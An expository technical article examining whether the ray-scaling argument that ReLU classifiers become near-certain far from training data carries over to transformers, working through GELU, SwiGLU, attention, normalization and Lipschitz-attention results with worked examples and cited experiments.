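# Whether the ReLU ray-scaling argument for overconfidence applies to transformers

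## What does the ray-scaling argument prove about ReLU networks?

A neural network classifier assigns each input a probability for every class in a fixed list, and these probabilities sum to 1. It is overconfident when the probability it gives its top class is higher than its accuracy justifies. Overconfidence is most harmful on inputs unlike anything in the training set, where a doctor or an engineer would want the network to be uncertain. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018, mostly cited as 2019) proves that, for networks built from a very common component called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes the network almost certain of some class. This is called the ray-scaling argument because the inputs αx, for one x and every positive number α,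 form a ray from the origin.

Transformers contain several parts that the theorem does not cover. Whether its conclusion still holds for transformers depends on which assumptions the proof uses.

### Logits, softmax and ReLU

For each of K classes a classifier computes a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

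The confidence is the largest softmax probability. It depends only on the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit introduces a common factor that cancels. With two classes whose logits differ by g ≥ 0, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). This approaches 1 as g grows, and softmax does not limit g.

A ReLU network computes its logits in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Every layer except the last, called the readout, then applies the ReLU function, max(0, t), to each entry, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

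For positive α, max(0, αt) equals α·max(0, t). In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input x by α therefore scales every layer's output by α, including the logits. In a toy network whose last hidden layer holds two features, 3 and 4, and whose readout is the identity matrix, each feature is the logit of one class. Scaling the features by α keeps their ratio at 3 to 4 but increases the gap between the logits from 1 to α when α is greater than 1. The confidence is 0.731 at α = 1, passes 99.9% at about α = 6.9, and reaches 0.99995 at α = 10.

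Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) made essentially this point before the theorem existed, in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*. They proved as a lemma that multiplying all logits by a factor above 1 raises the largest softmax probability. They illustrated this with VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, and one ImageNet photograph. The classifier's confidence was 0.8791 at 0.7 times the photograph's normal intensity, 0.9249 at normal intensity, and 0.9687 at 1.3 times normal intensity.

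From this they concluded that an input with a larger norm always gets higher confidence than one with a smaller norm. This is too strong, because even without biases the comparison holds only between points on the same ray, and VGG-16 has biases. The three confidences do not fit a bias-free network. If the logits simply scaled, the log-odds of the winning class (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) would be a concave function of the factor, so each equal step in intensity would add no more than the step before. But the log-odds rise by 0.53 from 0.7 to 1 and by 0.92 from 1 to 1.3. This must be partly due to biases or to the usual subtraction of an average colour before the first layer, which acts like a bias, so a proof for real networks has to account for biases.

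### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

For any particular input, each hidden unit is either on (its sum is positive and ReLU keeps it) or off. Write the on/off pattern of a layer as a diagonal matrix Σ, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Applying ReLU is then the same as multiplying by Σ, and a network with two hidden layers computes

f(x) = W₃Σ₂(W₂Σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

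Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Vx + a, where

V = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁W₁ and a = W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁b₁ + W₃Σ₂b₂ + b₃

As long as the pattern stays the same, V and a don't change either, so the whole network is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). This also holds for networks with more layers, where the products are just longer.

The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region with flat sides. Given the states of the earlier layers, a single linear inequality in x determines whether a hidden unit is on. Each unit therefore contributes one half-space, and the region is the overlap of all these half-spaces. The region is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so it has finitely many regions. Hein and colleagues note that the same description applies to convolutional and residual layers, skip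 connections, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU.

The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one output consists of finitely many straight pieces, and the last piece on each side continues forever. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network fitted to x² on the interval from −3 to 3. Beyond 3, the network roughly follows the tangent, 6x − 9, so at x = 6 it returns about 27, where the true value is 36. The training data affect the output there only through the slope of the last piece. In a classifier, the logits extend linearly in the same way.

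### The theorem and its proof

The central step is Hein and colleagues' lemma that for any x there is some α₀ beyond which every point αx lies in the same region. Suppose the ray kept changing regions forever. Since there are only finitely many regions, it would eventually re-enter one it had left. But each region is convex, so it would contain the entire segment between the two visits, and the ray could not have left it in between.

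Inside that final region the logits are affine, so along the ray the logit of class k is

fₖ(αx) = α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ

where vₖ is the k-th row of V and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Each logit is a straight line in α with its own slope and its own starting offset. The line with the largest slope eventually overtakes all the others, whatever the offsets, and its lead keeps growing in proportion to α. If k is the class with the largest slope, its probability is

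1 / (1 + Σₗ exp(−α⟨vₖ − vₗ, x⟩ + aₗ − aₖ))

with the sum running over the other classes. Every exponent goes to minus infinity, so the probability goes to 1. This is how the proof disposes of biases: they affect the offsets, and a fixed offset loses to any difference in slope once α is large.

Let V and a describe a ReLU classifier on each of its regions, and suppose that no region's V has two identical rows. Then, by Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues, for almost any x and any ε > 0 there is an α > 0 and a class k such that softmax gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at αx. That probability tends to 1 as α grows without bound.

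"Almost any" excludes ties. Two classes with different rows have equal slopes only where ⟨vₖ − vₗ, x⟩ = 0. This set is a hyperplane with zero volume, so an x drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of lying on it. In the toy network, with inputs equal to features, the tie is the diagonal, so the features (3, 3) give a confidence of 0.5 at every α.

The condition on rows rules out a different sort of tie. If two classes share the same winning row, the gap between their logits stays at the difference of their offsets, and the confidence settles at some value below 1. The condition is stronger than the proof requires, because identical rows do no harm if they belong to losing classes or to a bounded region, which no ray stays in. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and say a violation is "hardly imaginable" in a normally trained network whose output is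 not constant. Constant output can occur, though, if every unit of some hidden layer is off throughout the final region. V is then the zero matrix, so all its rows are identical and the network gives the same probabilities from there outward.

The theorem does not specify how large α must be. Ignoring offsets, if the winning slope exceeds every other slope by at least δ, then α = ln((K − 1)/ε) / δ is enough for a confidence of 1 − ε. For ten classes and 99.9% confidence, that is about 9.1/δ. But δ depends on the trained weights and the direction of x, and it can be tiny. Here, "far from the training data" means only that α is large, so the theorem does not cover unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size, such as a photograph of an animal that is not among the classes.

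The result rules out correcting the overconfidence after training. Dividing all logits by a constant temperature divides every slope by that constant, so confidence still approaches 1, as Hein and colleagues note. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs never rejects these inputs. The overconfidence comes from the architecture, since radial basis function networks, whose unit activations fade with distance from the training points, approach equal class probabilities instead.

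Later papers showed that the whole input need not grow. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved the same limit when only one feature goes to infinity, as when a single laboratory value in a patient's record is far out of range. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, proved it for any subset of features. They predict a patient's stage of disease from a brain scan and a date, and only the date moves far from the training data. In their proof, the fixed features multiplied by their first-layer weights add up to a constant, which acts as one more bias. They find networks near the limit only a few years past the dates of the observations, so the limit matters in their setting.

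Their corollary keeps the original condition on whole rows of V, which is not quite enough. For example, if the two logits are x₂ and x₁ + x₂, the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1) differ, but the gap between the logits stays at x₁ as x₂ goes to infinity. The condition has to apply to the part of V that multiplies the growing features. Ulmer and Cinà apply it there, requiring that the column for the scaled feature have no repeated entries. They also require that V have no zero entries. On their two-dimensional test problem, about 6.3% of the plotted points violated this second requirement, all in one corner of the plane.

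### Scaling noise until the network is sure

Hein and colleagues also tested the construction on image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The MNIST classifier was a small convolutional network, and the others were residual networks (ResNets). They drew 10,000 images of uniform random noise, multiplied each by a growing α, and recorded the smallest α at which the confidence reached 99.9%. They then took the median of these values.

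"Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and ..." compares ordinary training with a method it introduces, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET). In ACET, half of every training batch consists of noise images, and an extra term in the loss penalizes high confidence on them. The penalty applies at the point near each noise image where a search finds the network most confident, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3.

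| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median α for 99.9% confidence, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median α for 99.9% confidence, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Share above 95% confidence after return to valid pixels, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Share above 95% confidence after return to valid pixels, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

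With ordinary training, the factors are modest. On MNIST, the noise needs to be only 1.5 times its normal brightness, and the toy network's factor of 6.9 is of the same order as the CIFAR figures. So the limit doesn't require extremely large distances, at least in these networks.

The ACET row is more instructive because ACET works as intended at ordinary brightness. On the unscaled test noise, it lowered mean confidence to 10% for the ten-class problems and 1% for CIFAR-100, an even split among the classes, while ordinary training left it between 46% and 83%. Test error hardly changed (8.44% against 8.87% on CIFAR-10). Yet scaling the input by about 50 restores near-certainty on SVHN, which is less than twice the factor needed after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the required factor is between five and six times the ordinary one. Training changes the slopes and borders of the regions, but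 scaling an input far enough still reaches a last region where the outputs change linearly.

The MNIST figure of 3.0 × 10¹⁵ suggests that the ACET network's logits are almost flat along many rays, close to the constant-output exception. At inputs of that size, rounding error alone could change the result, so it is safer to read the figure as "practically never". Hein and colleagues write that ACET needs a significantly higher factor than ordinary training, but on CIFAR-100 both medians are 9.9. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error; the bottom half of the table shows that the two networks clearly differ.

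Hein and colleagues use those lower rows to address an objection they raise themselves. Valid pixels lie between 0 and 1, so a scaled image is usually not a valid image, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. They therefore projected the scaled noise back into the valid range and counted how often the confidence still exceeded 95%. It nearly always did with ordinary training but rarely or never did with ACET, except on SVHN, where it did half the time.

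This is good evidence that the ordinary networks are overconfident on strange but valid images, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because projecting the image moves it off the ray. At each dataset's median scaling factor, about 96% of uniformly random pixels end up at the maximum value for SVHN and about 88% for CIFAR-10. The resulting input is a nearly white picture with dark specks, so the network's confidence depends on how it handles white pictures.

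### What the proof needs

The argument requires inputs that can be multiplied by any number. Images meet this requirement poorly, and categorical features don't meet it at all. Ulmer and Cinà write that for such features "reasoning in the limit is not available", and that some other account of the distance between training data and new data is needed instead. Words are categorical features, so the argument can't scale them either.

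The argument also requires finitely many regions, with an exactly affine map on each. If there were infinitely many, a ray could keep switching regions forever, and if the maps weren't affine, the logits might not become linear along the ray. Smooth activation functions such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU common in transformers, have no linear pieces. GELU behaves like ReLU for very large positive and negative inputs, but Ulmer and Cinà (2020) left open whether the argument extends to it, and Rocha and colleagues warn that results for ReLU don't automatically carry over to smooth activations.

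The last requirement is that no layer divide its input by the input's size. The requirement that the maps be affine already covers this, because dividing a vector by its length is not an affine operation. This one is separate because a single such division can remove the growth. For example, a layer normalization has almost the same output for (3α, 4α) whatever α is. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim that networks diverge far from the data to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization.

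A trained network with batch normalization still satisfies these premises. For each feature h, batch normalization subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of examples. At test time, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains, they are constants left over from training. The operation is then γ(h − μ)/σ + β, a linear map plus a shift, which can be merged into the weights of the neighbouring layer. If the toy network normalizes both features with a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2, γ = 1 and β = 0, the logits become (3α − 1)/2 and (4α − 1)/2. The gap between them is α/2, so α must be twice as large to reach the same confidence, but confidence still approaches 1 as α grows. Hein and colleagues do not discuss batch normalization, but it is a standard part of ResNets, and their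 theorem covers these networks because the operation is only a linear map plus a shift at test time.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The two open models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) use a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. An embedding table holds one learned vector for each token. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes the sum as the start of the residual stream, which is the running vector at each position. Every later block computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it.

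Attention blocks move information between positions. At each position, the block forms a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position it can attend to. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The block uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and applies a final linear map to the result. This softmax has the same formula as the one that produces the class probabilities, but it is a separate step. Several attention heads do this in parallel, with 64 per layer in the gpt-oss models.

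MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each position separately. Each block is a small feedforward network of the kind Theorem 3.1 describes, except that most current models use GELU or a gated unit called SwiGLU instead of ReLU. In the larger gpt-oss model, each block has 128 alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router selects four of them for each token.

Normalization comes before each block in most current language models, an arrangement called pre-norm. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) writes one layer as two updates of the residual stream x:

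u = x + Mixer(N(x))

x′ = u + FFN(N(u))

The mixer is usually attention, and FFN is the MLP block. N is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. A small constant inside the square root, here 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero. In both updates, the block takes a normalized copy of x or u as input, and its output is added to the unnormalized original. The 2017 transformer normalized the sum after each block (post-norm), and GPT-2 moved to normalizing each block's input (pre-norm).

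After the last block, a pre-norm model normalizes the residual stream once more. A single linear map, the readout, then turns the result into one logit per vocabulary token. Language-model researchers call this map the unembedding. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes these final steps for models in the style of Meta's Llama. In an image transformer, the embedding is a linear map applied to patches of pixels, so the inputs are real numbers, and the readout has one row per image class.

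Some recent models don't have attention in every layer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call hybrid designs mainstream in *ArchSpace*, citing Qwen3.5, which has three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent mechanism, for each layer of full attention. In *Does the Mixer Matter?*, the two updates have the same form whichever mixer they contain.

In the toy network the features (3α, 4α) went straight into the readout. In a pre-norm transformer the final normalization comes between the two.

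## Do GELU, SwiGLU or softmax attention stop the growth by themselves?

Transformers differ from the networks in Theorem 3.1 in their activation functions and attention, as well as their normalizations. If the activation functions or attention kept the logits bounded, the ray-scaling argument would fail even without normalization, but neither does. Without normalization, the logits grow in proportion to α with GELU and softmax attention, as they do with ReLU, and much faster with SwiGLU.

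### GELU and Swish turn into ReLU

GELU multiplies its input t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Swish multiplies t by σ(βt), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) and β is a positive constant. Swish with β = 1 is called SiLU. In both GELU and Swish, the multiplier rises smoothly from near 0 for very negative t to near 1 for very positive t. ReLU has the same form, except that its multiplier jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0.

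Scaling the input makes the smooth rise look like the jump. For GELU,

GELU(αt) / α = t · Φ(αt)

and as α grows, Φ(αt) goes to 1 if t is positive and to 0 if t is negative. At t = 1 the ratio is 0.841 for α = 1 and 0.9987 for α = 3. At t = −1 it is −0.159 and −0.0013. The limit is max(0, t), which is ReLU.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) define this property generally in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. A function φ is asymptotically homogeneous of degree n if, as α grows, φ(αt)/αⁿ tends to a function that is not zero everywhere and itself scales exactly as αⁿ. They prove that GELU and Swish have degree 1, with ReLU as the limit.

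They also show that tanh and the sigmoid have degree 0, so an activation function can stop the growth by itself. In a network with tanh units, every hidden value lies between −1 and 1, so no logit can exceed its bias plus the sum of the absolute values of its readout weights. If the toy network applied tanh to its features 3α and 4α, both would approach 1 as α grows, and the confidence would approach 0.5. Large readout weights would still allow a confidence near 1. But transformers don't use tanh in their MLP blocks.

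The ray-scaling argument extends to GELU, which Ulmer and Cinà left open, and the proof does not rely on linear regions. Let f be the GELU network and g a network with the same weights but with ReLU units and no biases, so that g(αx) = αg(x). The proof uses the fact that GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17 (0.28 for SiLU).

Suppose the vector entering some layer of f is αu plus an error that stays below a fixed size however large α becomes. The layer's weights and bias turn this into αWu plus an error that is still bounded. Applying ReLU would give α·ReLU(Wu) plus a bounded error, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Applying GELU instead changes each entry by at most another 0.17. The input αx has no error to begin with, so the argument can run through all the layers, and at the end

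f(αx) = αg(x) + r

where every entry of r lies between −R and R. The constant R depends on the weights and biases of f, but not on x or α.

Dividing by α shows that f(αx)/α tends to g(x) as α grows. If one logit of g(x) exceeds all the others by at least δ, its lead in f(αx) is at least αδ − 2R, so the confidence tends to 1. With K classes, the confidence is at least 1 − ε once α reaches (ln((K − 1)/ε) + 2R) / δ. The logits of g are the slopes ⟨vₖ, x⟩ from the ReLU proof, and the 2R term accounts for both the offsets and the rounded corners of GELU.

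In the toy network, passing the features 3α and 4α through GELU gives a gap of 1.004 at α = 1, compared with 1 for ReLU. By α = 10, the two gaps agree to many decimal places.

The exceptions to the ReLU argument also apply here. If two classes tie for the largest logit in g(x), the gap between them in f never exceeds 2R, and the confidence stays below some value less than 1. Such ties are as rare as in ReLU networks. The other exception is a direction in which every unit of some layer of g is off, so that the logits of f approach constants. In a layer of 100 units with random weights, each as likely to be positive as negative, a given direction turns off every unit with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Trained weights aren't random, but a residual connection makes this exception even rarer, because it carries αu past the layer even when every unit is off.

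### SwiGLU squares the scale

*Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up SwiGLU blocks, lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use them. Each block has three weight matrices and computes

W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit thus takes two dot products with the input, passes one of them (the gate) through SiLU, and multiplies it by the other (the value).

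A SwiGLU unit multiplies a value by a SiLU gate, so its output can grow quadratically along a ray. If the gate's dot product with x is a and the value's is b, the unit's output at αx is αb · SiLU(αa). Divided by α², this tends to b · max(0, a) as α grows. The output grows as α² when a is positive and fades to zero when a is negative. In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) contrast this quadratic growth with ReLU, GELU and Swish, which grow at most linearly.

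If the toy network has two SwiGLU units, both with a = 1, one with b = 3 and the other with b = 4, the gap between the logits is α · SiLU(α), which is close to α² for large α. At α = 1 the confidence is 0.675, slightly below the ReLU network's 0.731, because SiLU(1) is less than 1. But it passes 99.9% at about α = 2.7, compared with 6.9 for the ReLU network. At α = 10 the gap is about 100, and the confidence is within about 10⁻⁴⁴ of 1.

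Each additional SwiGLU layer squares the growth, from α² to α⁴ to α⁸. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* that degrees multiply when layers follow one another. They study how networks behave as the weights grow during training, but their definition also applies to growth in the input. SwiGLU has degree 2 in its input, so L layers have degree 2ᴸ. When a residual connection adds a block's input to its output, the sum has the higher of the two degrees.

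The figure is an upper limit because the leading term vanishes in some directions. For example, if every gate in a block is off, the block adds nothing and the residual stream keeps growing at the power it had before. Confidence still approaches 1 whenever a single class has the largest coefficient at the highest power where the logits differ.

With ten SwiGLU layers and no normalization, the degree is 1,024. Making a large input 10% larger would then multiply the leading term by about 2 × 10⁴², which is more than 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent. A deep SwiGLU network without normalization would therefore overflow before we could observe its confidence converging.

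### Quadratic growth in trained models

Language models normalize the input of each SwiGLU block, so their training doesn't directly measure growth along a ray, but it does show the effect of the quadratic term. Fishman, Chmiel, Banner and Soudry trained a 7-billion-parameter model of the Llama 2 design in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits, which limits it to a narrow range. The training loss diverged after about 200 billion tokens of text, while the same model trained normally in a 16-bit format. Earlier FP8 experiments had stopped at 100 billion tokens, before the problem appeared.

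Fishman and colleagues traced the divergence to a few hidden units with very large outputs. In one such unit, the gate and value weights were almost uncorrelated after 8 billion tokens, but between 125 and 210 billion tokens their correlation rose sharply and their norms grew. When the two weight vectors point the same way, the unit's output is close to the square of one dot product, which is the largest value that vectors of those lengths can produce. Alignment therefore affects the coefficient of α², but the output grows as α² because the gate and value are multiplied together.

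They also state a theorem that weight decay forces this alignment in units whose gates are nearly always fully on or fully off. They derive two equations, w₁ = Aw₂ and w₂ = Aw₁, with A a symmetric matrix, and conclude that w₁ and w₂ are equal or opposite. That doesn't follow if A has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues. For instance, if A is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, then w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1) satisfy both equations but are perpendicular. The measured correlations are therefore better evidence of alignment than the theorem.

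In a more decisive test, only the output of SwiGLU stayed in 16 bits while everything else used FP8, and the divergence disappeared. The proposed remedy, Smooth-SwiGLU, divides each hidden unit by a suitable factor before rounding to 8 bits and multiplies by the same factor afterwards. This changes how the numbers are represented but not the function, so the quadratic growth remains.

*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that pre-norm and gated units in general, not only SwiGLU, amplify such outliers. The team behind the open language model Apertus switched its 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens (*Apertus*, 2025). Training ran 26% faster and stayed stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose and the team went back to the old format. This delay resembles the one in the Llama 2 experiment, though the cause may be different. A later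 design with its normalizations in a different order had fewer large outliers and trained stably in FP8.

The clearest account of the quadratic term comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They study massive activations, which are entries of the residual stream that reach the thousands at a handful of tokens. In Llama 2 7B, one early SwiGLU block creates them and a block near the end cancels them, so they don't reach the logits. At the affected tokens, SiLU passes its input through almost unchanged, and each output of the block is approximately a quadratic function of the normalized input h. For the outputs that spike, one direction s dominates this function, which reduces to

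λ(s · h)²

with a very large λ. Normalization has fixed the length of h, so only its angle to s can vary. The output spikes because h points along s, and a token with a longer residual vector gains nothing.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same quadratic form but finds a simpler trigger. The spike appears once a single entry of the block's input is large enough (or, in some models, small enough).

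Sun and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different blocks in place of SwiGLU. The largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU, 3,369 with GELU, 688 with a single linear layer and 637 with attention layers only. Because GELU produced nearly the same peak as SwiGLU, squaring is not necessary for large activations. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) also found spikes in MLP blocks without gates, as the GELU result had already shown. It presents this as a point against Sun and colleagues and calls spikes a general property of transformer language models, but Sun and colleagues describe the choice of block only as a strong influence on the size of the spikes, not as a requirement.

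These experiments confirm that trained SwiGLU blocks use their quadratic term, and that the term can produce values hundreds of times the usual size from an input vector of normal length. None of them scaled up the input, so the case for α² growth along a ray still depends on the algebra, which is simple enough to need little experimental support.

### Attention picks one token

An attention block processes several tokens at once, so we have to choose what to scale. Suppose first that we multiply every token vector by α, as when someone brightens a whole image. Queries, keys and values then grow by a factor of α, and the scores, which are products of queries and keys, grow by a factor of α².

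As α grows, the softmax over these scores puts more of the weight on the token with the highest score. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 2 at α = 1, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. At α = 3 the scores are 9 and 18, and the second token has a weight of 0.9999. In the limit, the token with the highest score gets all the weight, which is known as hard attention. The block's output approaches α times that token's value vector, so it grows linearly.

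Softmax attention's output can't grow faster than linearly in α, because a weighted average of value vectors can't be longer than the longest one. Linear attention uses the scores as weights without a softmax. It multiplies scores of size α² by values of size α, so its output grows as α³, and Cai and colleagues give it degree 3 in its input. They leave softmax attention out of their classification because the softmax's output is bounded and their definition starts at degree 1.

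So the softmax removes two powers of α but leaves the one from the values. It has no effect at the first token of a text, because that token can attend only to itself. That token's only weight is always 1, so attention reduces to a fixed linear map.

Together, these results describe a whole transformer with GELU blocks, softmax attention, real-valued inputs such as pixels, and no normalization. As α grows, its output at αx, divided by α, approaches the output at x of a simpler network with ReLU units, hard attention and no biases. The vectors that encode position drop out like biases because they don't grow with the image. The simpler network's output scales exactly with its input, because multiplying all attention scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest. If the simpler network has a unique largest logit at x, the transformer's confidence at αx approaches 1.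 The same happens with SwiGLU blocks, except that the output grows as a higher power of α.

Exact ties between attention scores rarely interfere. Two identical image patches have identical values in the limit, so it doesn't matter how the weight is divided between them.

### Scaling one token

The outcome can differ when only one token grows, such as an image patch with a corrupted sensor reading. At another position, the query stays fixed, so its score for the growing token is αc, where c is the dot product of that query with the token's original key. Its scores for all other tokens don't change.

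If c is positive, the growing token's weight approaches 1 and the output grows with α. If c is negative, the weight shrinks like exp(−α|c|). This is faster than the value grows, since the value is only multiplied by α, so the token's contribution goes to zero and the output approaches an average over the remaining tokens. If c is exactly zero, the weight stays between 0 and 1.

With one other token, whose score and value are both zero, the output is αv · σ(αc), where v is the growing token's value. This is Swish again, as a function of α. With v = 1 and c = 1, the output is 9.9995 at α = 10. With v = 1 and c = −1, it peaks at 0.28 near α = 1.3 and falls to 0.0005 by α = 10.

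The growing token's own position behaves differently, because its query grows too. Its score for itself scales as α², and its scores for other tokens scale as α. If the self-score is positive, the token attends only to itself and the head's output grows. If the self-score is negative, the token attends to the other token with the highest score, and the head's output stays bounded. In either case, the residual connection carries the growing vector forward.

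The growth therefore reaches the logits if the classifier reads the growing token's position or averages over all positions. If the classifier reads another position, the growth has to pass through at least one head with a positive c. In the ReLU networks that Hoffmann and Klein studied, growth in any subset of features was enough for certainty. Attention can prevent this when only some tokens grow, but with dozens of heads in every layer, it would be surprising if every head blocked the growth.

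### Attention can be steep without being large

Researchers have separately studied how quickly the output of attention can change with its input. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant K such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

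The proof looks at a token whose vector is zero. All its scores are zero, so it attends equally to every token and its output is their mean. How fast this output changes when the token moves away from zero depends on how spread out the tokens are. If each token is a single number, the rate is 1/N plus a times the variance of the tokens, where N is the number of tokens and a is the product of the query and key weights. The variance can be arbitrarily large, so the rate can be too.

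With tokens 0, 100 and −100 and a = 1, the output at the first token is 0. If that token moves to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 10 and −10, so nearly all the weight goes to the second token and the output jumps to about 100. If the other two tokens were 1,000 and −1,000 instead, a step of 0.01 would make the output jump by about 1,000.

Yet the output never leaves the range from −100 to 100. Kim and colleagues note that attention maps each token to a point in the convex hull of the inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The theorem is about how steeply the output changes between neighbouring inputs, while the ray-scaling argument is about how large the output gets far from the data. Being Lipschitz doesn't imply being bounded, or the reverse. ReLU networks are Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than the product of the norms of their weight matrices, yet they become certain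 far from the data. A function that oscillates ever faster between −1 and 1 is bounded but not Lipschitz.

Kim and colleagues also proposed an alternative, L2 attention, which scores each query and key by minus the squared distance between them. It is Lipschitz if queries and keys share the same weights, but its output still grows along a ray. With shared weights, each token is at distance zero from itself, and multiplying every token by α multiplies the other squared distances by α². In the limit, each token attends only to itself, so the output grows linearly.

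The measured practical benefit of L2 attention was that deeper transformers could be trained. On a character-level language task with a fixed learning rate, dot-product transformers failed to train beyond 10 layers, while those with L2 attention trained with up to 18, the most that fit on one processor.

Bounding the inputs also restores the Lipschitz property. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes bounds for dot-product attention when the inputs lie within a ball of fixed radius. These bounds grow with the radius and the sequence length. Kim and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant may still be very large even when the inputs are bounded.

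### Does dot-product attention make transformers overconfident?

Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* that transformers tend to be overconfident because dot-product attention "can barely preserve distance for the unbounded input domain". They reason that larger logits mean higher confidence, and that a Lipschitz network can't change its output much when its input changes slightly, which should keep it from becoming too sure of unfamiliar inputs.

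The second step doesn't hold far from the data, because the Lipschitz condition limits the change per unit of distance and the distance has no limit. A linear classifier with logits 3x and 4x is Lipschitz and approaches certainty as x grows.

A model called LRFormer takes the squared distances used in L2 attention, divides them by the norm of the query matrix and by a measure of the input's size, and multiplies the result by a tuning constant. When all tokens grow by a factor of α, the squared distances grow by α² and each divisor grows by α. The scores therefore stay the same, and the growth doesn't push the model toward hard attention. But the attention weights still multiply values that grow by α, so this change wouldn't fix transformers' overconfidence if growth along a ray were the cause.

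The guarantee for the whole model is also too weak to rule anything out. Ye and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of a layer normalization by N · max|γ| / √ε, where N is the length of the vector, γ its learned scales and ε the small constant that prevents division by zero. With vectors of 768 numbers, scales of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 768,000. Each layer has two such normalizations and their bounds multiply, so twelve layers give a factor of about 10¹⁴¹, not counting attention or the MLP blocks.

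Their experiments should be considered separately, since a method can work for reasons other than the ones its authors give. The most relevant comparison uses CIFAR-100, changes only the attention mechanism, and reports two measures, for which lower is better. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class.

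| Attention mechanism | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 0.066 | 0.580 |
| L2 | 0.048 | 0.582 |
| Scaled cosine similarity | 0.028 | 0.626 |
| LRFormer | 0.018 | 0.538 |

All four models were about 85% accurate. The three Lipschitz mechanisms all had lower calibration error than dot-product attention, and LRFormer's error was less than a third of dot-product attention's. In the other column, only LRFormer beat dot-product attention. L2 attention was no better, and cosine attention was clearly worse. If the lack of a Lipschitz constant were the main problem, L2 attention should have improved both measures.

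The figures are also the best test results across training, reported without the spread over repeated runs. Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a fall in it could come from correcting either, although overconfidence is the more likely fault in large image classifiers.

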